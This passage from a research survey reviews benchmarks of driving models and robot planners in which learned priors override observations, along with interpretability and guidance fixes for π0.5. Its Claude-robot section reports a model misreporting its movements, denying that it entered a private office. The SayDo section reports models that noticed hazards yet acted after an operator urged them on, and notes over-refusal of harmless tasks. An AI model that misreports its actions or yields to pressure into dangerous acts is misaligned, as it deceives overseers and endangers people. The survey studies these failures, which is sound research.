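| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 1.9 |

DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, and the rest are vision-language-action models. Alpamayo 1.5 gained the most, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe in its best case, the standing pedestrian in NVIDIA's images.

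These stops were physically possible. If a car holds its speed, an object *τ* seconds ahead is at distance *d* = *vτ*, and the braking formula reduces to *a* = *v*/(2*τ*). The fastest cars in the test were travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, or 11.1 metres per second. When the object was 2 seconds ahead, they needed to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared. At half a second, they would have needed 11.1, more than the roughly 8 that a passenger car can manage on a dry road. Almost no model gained anything at half a second, but this is weak evidence because many of those collisions were unavoidable.

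The newer Alpamayo 2 did worse than Alpamayo 1.5 with standing pedestrians. Its reasoning traces mentioned the pedestrian in the lane about as often (56% of cases, compared with 60% for Alpamayo 1.5), but it braked less. When a stationary car was inserted, only 33% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces and 24% of Alpamayo 2's described it as stationary. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models expect a vehicle ahead to be moving, which would be a prior about traffic, separate from the ego-history shortcut.

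Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its NAVSIM benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but its reaction to a stationary car weakened. At speeds below 20 kilometres per hour, its gain from seeing the car fell from 10.4 points to 3.3. The action generator also changed after the first stage, so the extra training may not explain the whole drop.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the opposite edit and erased real pedestrians from recorded frames. They tested six models, including Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA, on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. They counted a response as avoidance if the plan made with the pedestrian visible differed by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more clearance. By this measure, the models avoided the pedestrian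 in 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%).

Most of those cases involved a false speed. The recorded car was usually standing still, so Yang and colleagues also told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. This could conflict with the earlier frames that some models receive. At the recorded speed, one case in 53 counted as avoidance, which is the same rate, but the sample is very small. They also examined only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, so later braking would not count.

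They made another edit that darkened the images to resemble night but usually left the pedestrian recognisable. On nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as the darkening did, for every model. Some response to darkness is reasonable, since a careful driver may slow down at night. Three of the models planned to drive faster instead, by 12% to 37%. (Two other benchmarks use changed scenes mainly to examine reasoning: *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes objects from camera frames, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the change in words.)

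Alpamayo-1.5 reacted much more strongly in Theodoridis and colleagues' test than in Yang and colleagues', perhaps partly because Theodoridis and colleagues always put the object directly in the car's path. Unfamiliar input probably matters too, since Alpamayo-1.5's gain with standing pedestrians was only half as large on NAVSIM images, which came from fewer cameras than usual and were spaced further apart in time. Tests that don't match a model's usual input can therefore understate its reactions.

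*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of hazards, including collapsed road surfaces and blocked lanes. The researchers used an image-editing model to add hazards to nuScenes scenes, producing 3,181 edited scenes. All seven planners they tested usually entered the hazard region, at rates from 78.1% for ST-P3 to 92.1% for DrivoR, neither of which uses a language model. Impromptu VLA changed its path most when the hazard appeared, by 2.2 metres on average, but still entered the region 78.9% of the time, so a large change in path does not by itself show that a model avoids the hazard.

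Editing can distort these results in either direction. A model might fail to recognise an unnatural-looking pedestrian, or it might react to a visual flaw unrelated to the hazard. When Yang and colleagues pasted erased patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5% to 17% as much as when a pedestrian was erased. A detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of their erased images. But the models also rarely avoided the real pedestrians in the unedited images, so an artificial appearance can't fully explain the weak reactions.

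All three benchmarks with edited images score a single plan, so they don't show whether a car would have braked a second later. Cercola and colleagues' closed-loop tests give less reason to expect Alpamayo-1.5 to correct itself in this way, but most of the other models have not been tested like this.

### Unfamiliar situations in closed loop

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested models in closed loop on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA situation, and the other introduces a specific change at the same place with the same traffic. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to complete.

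The largest losses came from situations that called for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. On these routes, the four strongest models' scores, which combine driving quality and success, fell by an average of 53.6%. Poor vision can't explain all of these failures. PlanT 2.0, one of the four, receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of images, yet its score fell by 69.5% on blocked roads. TransFuser++, which has a camera and a laser scanner, detected a vehicle across the road in one example and still planned to drive at full speed.

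When a wall blocked the road, all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. Four of the five walls carried a full-size photograph of a road, which might look real to a camera but would not to a laser scanner. The models also failed at the fifth wall, which had no such photograph.

The cause could also be a gap in the training data rather than a prior. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that standard CARLA data rarely show a car stopping and waiting at a blocked road, so the models may not have learned to do so. The models do stop for pedestrians and stop signs, which suggests that they lack the rule for when to stop more than the ability to stop.

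The construction-site tests give clearer evidence that the model learned to rely on a cue. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 when the site had its usual traffic cones and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, perhaps because cones often stand there. This resembles a scene shortcut, in which a familiar arrangement triggers a practised manoeuvre whether or not the lane is blocked.

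SimLingo, a VLA trained in CARLA, had particular trouble with people walking along its lane. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. Its text output often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute these errors to the language used in its training, which would make them the result of a language prior, but the collisions don't show that the text influenced the driving.

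Models performed better when the correct response was familiar and only its cause looked different. The four strongest models' performance fell by an average of 7.2% when, for example, animals replaced pedestrians or stickers covered part of a stop sign. They also did well when the added object was irrelevant, although a model that ignored everything unfamiliar would do well there too. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation because CARLA is only partly realistic.

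### Opposite instructions in the same scene

Researchers can also keep the road scene fixed and change the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave driving models two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, such as turning left and going straight, in separate closed-loop runs from the same starting point. A model that turned left regardless of the instruction would succeed in only one of the runs.

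The tests used 64 pairs of instructions in the CARLA simulator, each in three wordings, and 30 pairs in reconstructions of real streets. Across the six main systems in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs came from pairs in which the system failed the other instruction. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed both instructions in only 2 of 192 cases (1.04%). LMDrive had the highest success rate on single instructions, at 12.2% of runs, but never completed both instructions in a pair.

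The 93.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because, when success is rare, most successful runs will be paired with a failed one even if the two outcomes are unrelated. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded in 31 of 384 runs, about 8%. It completed two pairs, and about one would be expected if its successes were randomly distributed. The low totals could result from poor execution as well as from ignoring the instruction. Under looser criteria, Alpamayo 1.5 completed 30.7% of the CARLA pairs and SimLingo completed 35.9%, but looser criteria are also easier to meet by chance.

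Predicted paths provide better evidence that the instructions have little influence, because comparing them doesn't depend on whether a model can complete the manoeuvre. On 441 pairs from a collection of difficult real driving scenes, the reference paths for the two alternatives were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the paths that four models predicted were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart.

In the reconstructed streets, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. Alpamayo2-Super, a newer model in the family, also completed none. SimLingo had the only complete pair among the eight systems, obeying two different speed ranges. In another scene, Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded when told to keep its lane and failed when told to move to the left lane. It may have been following the look of the road (a scene shortcut) or continuing its recent motion (an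 ego-history shortcut). You and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish the two because both inputs stayed the same.

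## Tests of language models that plan a robot's actions

In many robots, a general language model or VLM chooses the next step and other software, such as an ordinary motion program or a VLA, carries it out. This planner receives an instruction and either an image or a written description of the scene, then outputs a step like "pick up the cup". In Hi Robot, a system in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a VLM sends short commands to a VLA.

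*VagueBench* (2026) summarises the planner's part in each round as

*z* = *f*(*I*, *o*, *h*),

where *I* is the instruction, *o* the current observation, *h* the history of earlier steps and *z* the plan. The robot's attempt at the plan produces a new observation, and the next round begins.

Because the plan is text, a language prior can add an object such as a washing machine to it, whether or not the room contains one.

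Planners have become much better at feasible tasks. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a general VLM directed the arm's movements itself and succeeded in 92.1% of test episodes on RoboMME, a benchmark that requires remembering earlier events. That score doesn't measure what a planner does when the task doesn't fit the scene.

### Goals that include missing objects

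*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) deliberately created such mismatches. It gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. The models had to turn the task into formal goals, such as "the book is inside the carton", that other software could use for planning. Because the list defined what was in the scene, poor vision cannot explain the errors.

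Chakraborty and colleagues took their tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and altered them in four ways to produce 2,574 prompts. One change made the task mention an object that was not in the room, for example by warning the robot not to bump into a printer. Another removed something the task needed, such as the books the robot had to pack into a carton. A third replaced names in the object list with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket". The last swapped in the objects of an unrelated scene so that, for example, a model had to put a book on a shelf in a room containing only a scanner, a table and a floor.

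The table shows what percentage of the objects in each model's output were not in the scene, for a selection of models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Unaltered | Absent object added to task | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
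| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

Some of these errors are weaker evidence of a language prior than others. In the printer example, the model added the goal of not touching the printer, which a robot can satisfy by doing nothing. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" hasn't misjudged the scene either, although software that looks up objects by name would fail. The last column and the column for removed objects give better evidence, because the goals there depend on things the scene lacks.

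The errors also depend on what a task usually involves. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, models tended to hallucinate the machine but not the soap. Hallucination rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where instructions typically describe direct actions such as placing a modem under a table. VirtualHome includes tasks such as writing an email, for which the model has to infer from its training that a computer and keyboard are needed.

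Chakraborty and colleagues gave three of the smaller models feedback and asked them to revise their answers, but the models often kept an object in their goals after the feedback had identified it as absent. In the unrelated scenes, Llama-3-8B had originally included 66% of the missing objects it was checked for. General advice reduced this to 59%, and feedback that named the absent objects reduced it to 25%. For Qwen-14B, the figures were 71%, 55% and 42%. A model might have included a missing book at first just because its job was to translate the request into goals, and the request mentioned a book. That explanation is less complete when the model keeps the book after feedback that it is absent.

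### Wrong plans made from real objects

Claude and Gemini models had some of the lowest rates of invented objects, but they still sometimes produced incorrect plans. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene had none, one model turned on the shower. When another was asked to pick up a cat, its output noted that there was no cat but then gave the goal of picking up some trousers. A request to wax the dust off a vehicle led to goals about removing dust from a bed and a door.

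In the cat example, the model changed its plan because of the observation, so the prior did not override the observation in the strict sense. The model's error was producing a plan when it should have produced none. Chakraborty and colleagues found that only Gemini 2.0 Flash explicitly rejected tasks, and it did so inconsistently.

HEAL's models date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates do not describe current planners. The study also examined only the written goals and did not have a robot act on them. A robot that searched for the missing book might have discovered the mistake, but one that turned on the shower would have received no error message.

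*From Language to Action* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. When told to put all the objects away, many language-model agents tried to shelve a large television. The simulator blocked this action, but the agents still put away the mug, box and cube. After a failed action, they generally made a new plan without human help. Feedback from failed actions can only correct mistakes that stop the robot from completing a step.

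### Instructions that a robot should question

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested newer planners on real photographs. They took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or ask about. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked most often, in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, did so in 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9.2%.

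These overall rates cover several problems. Only about 37% of the instructions conflict with the image, by naming an absent object, assuming something false about an object's state or asking for something physically impossible in the scene. The others are vague, contradict themselves or require a sense the robot lacks, such as smell. The six models did best when the instruction named a missing object, declining 41.3% of the time on average. When the instruction could refer to several objects, they usually just picked one and declined only 2.6% of the time.

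A false assumption about an object's state can lead to the wrong action even when the object is present. For example, one instruction was to turn off a monitor that was already off, and a robot that pressed the power button anyway would turn it on.

For missing objects, the photographs are weaker evidence than HEAL's lists because a photograph shows only part of a room. A robot asked for a rubber duck that isn't in view might reasonably look for it. Yeke and colleagues classified 287 of GPT 5.4's failures as cases where the model proposed a search and then planned as if it would succeed. That is a fault if the robot has no plan for not finding the object, but searching is often better than refusing. In 430 other failures, GPT 5.4 invented a specific target that the image did not support, which is much clearer evidence that an expectation replaced the observation.

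*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) shows how a planner can allow for what it cannot see. The robot had to put a bowl in a sink, but the bowl was inside a closed cabinet. A VLM planner consistently assumed that the bowl was within reach, so its plan began with the impossible step of going to the bowl and grasping it. The alternative system gave some probability to the bowl being hidden and planned to open the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. The VLM planner treated a guess about the bowl's location as a fact, but the guess did not override an observation, because the bowl was out of view.

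Yeke and colleagues also tested a prompt that explicitly told the models they could decline. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, it raised GPT 5.4 Mini's refusal rate from 15.4% to 88.3% and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's from 18.2% to 90.8%. The models could therefore recognise many of the problems but tended to act unless the prompt presented declining as an option. However, every instruction in the benchmark called for declining, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show how many valid instructions the new prompt would have caused the models to refuse.

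VLAs can respond to false premises in a similar way. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), when a false premise caused a VLA to fail a task it could otherwise do, its first 20 actions still tended to resemble those it took when the premise was true. Other researchers have trained VLAs to detect such premises.

### Hazards that only the scene reveals

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave current VLMs harmless-sounding instructions in scenes where following them would be dangerous. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In another, the robot has to mix a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The correct response in all 11 tasks is to decline and tell a person. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to go ahead, without giving new information about the hazard.

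Alt ran each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the hazard. Across six models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%. The safest models also showed signs of refusing or questioning harmless versions of the tasks too often.

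In 73% of the episodes with a hazardous action, the models identified the hazard in their output or reasoning before they acted. The hazard therefore had too little influence on their actions, but this doesn't mean that an expectation about the scene outweighed it. In some episodes, the model first refused and then gave in to the operator, which is better described as excessive obedience. The models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

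The remaining episodes are harder to classify. When the models worked step by step with feedback, their output did not mention the hazard in 32% of the episodes that ended badly. The models might have failed to detect the hazard, relied on a prior that the situation was normal, or taken the hazard into account without mentioning it.

In the task that most clearly contradicts common sense, the mug is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. None of 60 episodes went wrong when Alt described an imagined robot in chat. But models tried to grasp the mug in 50 of 60 episodes when they worked step by step from text, and in 30 of 60 in the simulator. A strong prior that mugs are real objects could explain these failures. However, Alt notes that the sensor log's wording allowed other legitimate readings of the scene, so the step-by-step text result may partly reflect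 an unclear description.

Perception may also have contributed to other changes between settings. In a task where lighting a candle could set fire to a curtain, 29 of 60 episodes were hazardous in the first chat setting, 57 with an image and 30 in the simulator. Some hazards are easier to recognise in one form than in another, even if every form contains the necessary information.

### Claude models in a simulated robot

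Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, using five Claude models and six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often behaved badly when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that much of the gap arises because the models often fail to understand their environment. Haiku 5.5 might have mistaken the knife for something harmless, or it might have recognised the knife and proceeded as though the usual, safe object were there. Only in the second case would a prior have overridden an observation, and the 30 deliveries alone do not show which case occurred.

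Another result is easier to classify. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 misreported the robot's movements by denying that the robot had entered a private office when it knew or suspected otherwise.

Alt found no measurable increase in hazardous actions for Claude Fable 5.2, whereas Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the Claude models did much worse when controlling a robot. The two results may be compatible, because SayDo always supplied the cue that revealed the hazard, which would make difficulty understanding the surroundings matter less. The studies also used different scenarios, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues included smaller models. They chose their scenarios to expose failures, so their rates do not estimate how often robots would fail in ordinary use.

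A little evidence comes from a physical robot arm, which GPT-6 Astra controlled using views from two cameras in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026). When told to wipe an object with a wet tissue, the model did so even though the object was a bare computer memory module. It also carried a cup of water over such a module. In both tasks, the risk was visible in the scene but not stated in the instructions. Each task was tried only once, so it is unclear whether the model failed to recognise the module, overlooked the danger from water, or recognised both and followed the instruction anyway.

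### Looking before acting

Stronger models were better at checking whether a plan fits the scene in some tests but not in others. Larger models generally invented fewer objects in HEAL, and the GPT and Claude models did far better than the open-weight models in SayDo. But GPT 5.4 and its two smaller versions declined Yeke and colleagues' instructions at similar rates.

More reasoning can make the problem worse. Yeke and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings lowered the rate at which GPT 5.4 models declined. They suggest that the extra reasoning helps a model construct a plausible workaround. HEAL reports a similar result in VirtualHome's unrelated scenes, where 36.0% of the objects in Gemini 2.5 Flash's output were absent with thinking mode on, compared with 18.4% with it off. Thinking did slightly reduce mentions of absent objects that the researchers had added to an otherwise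 feasible task. It may therefore help a model ignore a distraction without helping it conclude that a task is impossible.

Another possible remedy is to have the planner describe the scene first. *RoboAgent* (2026) includes such a step, in which the model answers a question about a particular object before it chooses an action. HEAL provides indirect evidence that a description can help. Chakraborty and colleagues gave three small VLMs tasks that mentioned an absent object, with the scene as an image, as text or as both. Adding the text to the image reduced the rate at which the models included the absent object by 7 to 13 percentage points, but the rate was still 24% to 36%. Those descriptions were accurate, whereas a planner that writes its own could mistakenly include the expected object and then plan from that error.

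A description also helps little if the model has already detected the problem, as it had in most of SayDo's hazardous episodes. Such a model needs a reason to stop, which may be why allowing Yeke and colleagues' planners to decline had such a large effect.

Some systems check the plan separately. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a verifier receives the image and the finished plan and looks for conflicts, such as an object that is not visible or one with something on top of it. If the verifier is itself a VLM, it may share the planner's priors. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) relies less on language for this step. Its planner treats the existence of an unseen object as a hypothesis, which the robot tests against a new observation from object detectors. If the detectors do not find the object, the system records the hypothesis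 as false. This test could catch the missing book in HEAL, but not the decision to turn on the shower, because the shower was there.

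## Tests inside the network and corrections applied while it runs

When π0.5 reaches for the place where the butter used to be, there are three possible causes. Robot training may have destroyed the link between the word "butter" and the butter in the image. The link may have survived but have no effect on the motion. Or it may affect the motion, but less than the remembered place does. The model needs more training in the first case, but a correction while it runs may be enough in the other two.

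Researchers can't distinguish these faults by behaviour alone, so they examine the network itself. Reading its activations shows what information they contain. To learn what affects the motion, researchers have to intervene, for example by blocking the flow of information between tokens or copying activations from one run into another.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the motion directly or through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether an object's name still picks out the object by measuring where in the image the name's tokens attended before and after the object was moved. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times the average attention from its own name, but only 1.3 times when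 the instruction named something else. In π0, those patches received 0.8 times the average attention from the object's own name.

Both models were built on PaliGemma, a VLM in which the name's attention does follow the object. The general-purpose version of π0 had lost this ability before fine-tuning on LIBERO, while that of π0.5 had kept it. The difference therefore arose during the earlier robot training, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that training caused it.

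Attention shows where a token draws information from, but not what effect that information has. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the attention mask while keeping the images and the instruction the same. One mask stopped the image tokens from attending to the instruction, so they could not pass it on to the motion generator. Another stopped the motion generator from attending to the instruction directly.

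They then repeated their test with swapped objects, with 200 episodes per condition. The table shows where the gripper first closed. It has no count of reaches to the suite's other training position, where the arm might have gone because of its training.

| Routes closed | π0.5: reached the moved object | π0.5: closed at old place | π0.5: completed the task | π0: reached the moved object | π0: closed at old place |
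|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 | 0 | 197 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0 | 126 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 | 0 | 198 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | 2 | 128 |

With the image route masked, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so visual grounding must have guided the arm in the 29 successful episodes. With the direct route masked, it reached the object more than twice as often. (That row shows more completed tasks than reaches because the table doesn't count the reaches in some completed episodes.) So visual information affects π0.5's motion but is often outweighed, which is a prior overriding an observation in the strict sense. In π0, neither mask freed the arm from the prior, which fits the loss of grounding in its attention.

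With either route closed, π0.5 still usually reached the object in the original scenes, where nothing had moved. This suggests that a mask doesn't cause many failures just by disturbing the network. The model reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route closed and, in a repeat of the experiment, in 213 of 250 with the image route closed. Most of the misses in the repeat came from a single task.

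In one task, Zhang and colleagues also gave the image tokens a request for the orange juice and the motion generator a request for a second object. The gripper closed where the second object had been during training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never closed there when the motion generator was given the juice request or no instruction. The direct route from the instruction to the motion generator can therefore send the gripper to a remembered place by itself.

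The masks don't completely separate memory from vision. π0.5 still went to the old place in 61 episodes with the direct route blocked, so the image tokens or the look of the scene must also send the arm there. In π0, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, while blocking the image route reduced closes at the old place from 197 to 126. Information about the remembered place seems to pass mainly through the image tokens in π0, so a correction designed around π0.5's direct route may not suit other VLAs.

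### How a name becomes a place

Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, traced how π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, turn a request into a destination. Their method, activation patching, copies some of the activations from a donor run into a recipient run and measures how the planned path changes. Let *τ* be the recipient's original path, *τ*′ its path after the copying, and *τ*\* the path it plans in the same scene when asked for the other object. The effect is

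E = (*τ*′ − *τ*) · (*τ*\* − *τ*) / |*τ*\* − *τ*|²

E is 1 if the copying moves the path all the way to the other object's path, and 0 if it has no effect in that direction.

Suppose the recipient run has an apple on the left, a banana on the right and a request for the apple. In the donor run, the fruits are swapped and the request is for the banana, so the target is again on the left. If the activations copied from the donor run represent "banana", the arm should now go right. If they represent "left", it should still go left.

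Swann and colleagues copied the information that the action expert receives from the backbone. In pairs like this one, where only the object's identity differed, the magnitude of E never exceeded 0.022. When the target's location differed, copying just three neighbouring layers of π0.5 gave an E above 0.7. The action expert therefore receives a target location that the backbone has already computed from the name and the image. In early layers, the name's token determines which object the arm goes to, and the image tokens supply the layout. In deeper layers, the location appears in the text tokens and, in π0.5, also in the image tokens.

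This finding complicates the account of the two routes. The instruction tokens in π0.5 can attend to the image, so the direct route could carry an object's current position as well as a remembered one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the direct route acts as a shortcut only because of what the model has learned.

The patching covered only the start of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and it did not test cases where a remembered location conflicted with the current one. A test on a real robot suggests that the layers identified by patching also matter later in the task. When Swann and colleagues let π0.5's action expert read only layers 14 to 16, the robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full model.

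### What probes and attention can prove

Probes are simple classifiers that test whether information is available inside a network. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't act on. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO Object scenes fixed but requested a different object. π0.5 headed for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 96.5%, yet probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both models.

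But the probes read the tokens of the instruction, which contains the object's name, so they could succeed even if the network had never connected the name to anything in the image. The result shows that the network retains the word, but not whether it can find the object.

Jiang and colleagues also show an example of π0.5's attention when the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm still went to the tomato sauce. They present the example as representative, but BBQ sauce is a poor choice because Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention picks out the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice by name, but not the BBQ sauce. A model can therefore lose its grounding for some objects and keep it for others.

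Jiang and colleagues also measured how much of what the action expert takes in through attention comes from the instruction tokens. In π0.5, the share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO and about 10% on a real robot. They call this contribution weak. However, the measure counts everything that arrives through image tokens as vision, including the information those tokens have absorbed from the instruction. A small share can also determine where the robot moves if the rest of the input is the same whichever object the user requests.

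They also found that fine-tuning on LIBERO changed what the instruction tokens' activations mainly reflect, from the requested object to the scene. This is consistent with the scene shortcut, but they note that it doesn't establish a cause.

π0.5 also behaved differently in this study than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where it went to the scene's usual target in only 36 of 200 episodes. Part of the gap comes from requests where both shortcuts lead to the same spot. These make up two in five of Jiang and colleagues' requests, but Zhang and colleagues avoided them. That overlap is too small to explain a rate of 86.5%, so the experiments must also differ in some other way.

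In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested which words have the most effect inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by altering the instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO's Long demonstrations. In GR00T, reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, while naming an object absent from the scene had about as little effect as using a synonym. One possible reason is that "right" still refers to a real place in the scene, whereas the name of an absent object doesn't give the arm a different place to move to. Because they compared every output with the original demonstration, they could tell whether a word influenced the motion, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

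Their study also shows that indirect measures can mislead. Reversing a direction changed GR00T's activations relatively little but had a large effect on its output, so the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. They also estimated the effects of patching from gradients, which takes far fewer runs than patching every layer, and then patched a sample of layers to check the estimates. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For direction words in π0.5, the two had opposite signs.

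### Amplifying the whole instruction

If the instruction has too little influence on the arm, an obvious correction is to amplify it. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which predicts the motion once with the instruction and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

*a*(CAG) = *a*(without) + *ω* · (*a*(with) − *a*(without))

When *ω* is 1, this gives the ordinary motion. Fang and colleagues use 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, because higher values make manipulation less accurate. The prediction without the instruction can come from the same model with an empty instruction, or from a second model trained without instructions.

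On LIBERO-CF, the CAG paper's benchmark of new requests in familiar scenes, the version of CAG with a second model raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7%. It also cut the share of episodes in which the arm completed the scene's original task from 60.9% to 36.2%. With OpenVLA-OFT, that share fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

On a real Franka arm, the second-model version raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Fang and colleagues point out that guidance cannot supply a missing skill. For four of the real tasks, they tested a model that had received no demonstrations of the requested task. CAG raised success on one task from three to eight trials out of ten, but the other three tasks stayed at zero. Each prediction took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the second model nearly doubled the memory required.

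CAG is based on the assumption that more influence from the instruction is better. That makes sense for the scene shortcut, but in the instruction shortcut the instruction sends the arm to the wrong place. For example, suppose positive numbers mean motion towards the butter's new place, negative numbers mean motion towards its old one, and the model predicts −0.4 with the instruction and −0.1 without it. With *ω* at 1.5, CAG gives −0.1 + 1.5 × (−0.3) = −0.55, so the arm moves towards the old place even faster.

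Zhang and colleagues observed this when they applied CAG to π0.5, using the version with an empty instruction. After the alphabet soup was moved, the unmodified model reached it in 21 of 50 episodes, but with CAG it did so in only 5. Most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. CAG did help the arm reach the orange juice, so its effect depends on which influence of the instruction is stronger for each object.

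### Adjusting the two routes separately

The masking results suggest strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one. Zhang and colleagues' Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) does so at each step of flow matching. Let *v* be the velocity that the action expert normally predicts. PSG predicts it again with each route blocked in turn and takes the differences:

*v*_g = *v* − *v*(image route blocked)

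*v*_d = *v* − *v*(direct route blocked)

These differences measure what each route contributes to the velocity at that step. PSG then replaces *v* with

*v* + *a*·*v*_g − *b*·*v*_d

Zhang and colleagues set *b* to 1, which removes the direct route's contribution entirely, since *v* − *v*_d is the velocity with that route blocked. They set *a* to 5, which adds five times the image route's contribution. For the image route, they stop only the main camera's tokens from reading the object names, because that is where they had found the grounding.

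In the butter example, suppose blocking the image route changes the velocity from −0.4 to −0.6, and blocking the direct route changes it to +0.1. Then *v*_g is 0.2 and *v*_d is −0.5. PSG gives −0.4 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, which points towards the butter's new place. PSG needs no extra training and no outside information about where the butter is.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' success rates for π0.5 with and without the two kinds of guidance. The CAG results use the version that needs no second model.

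| Test | Unmodified | CAG | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Swapped positions, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Swapped positions, average of three suites | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| New tasks in LIBERO-PRO | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| New requests in LIBERO-CF | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus | 85.8% | 75.9% | 82.5% |

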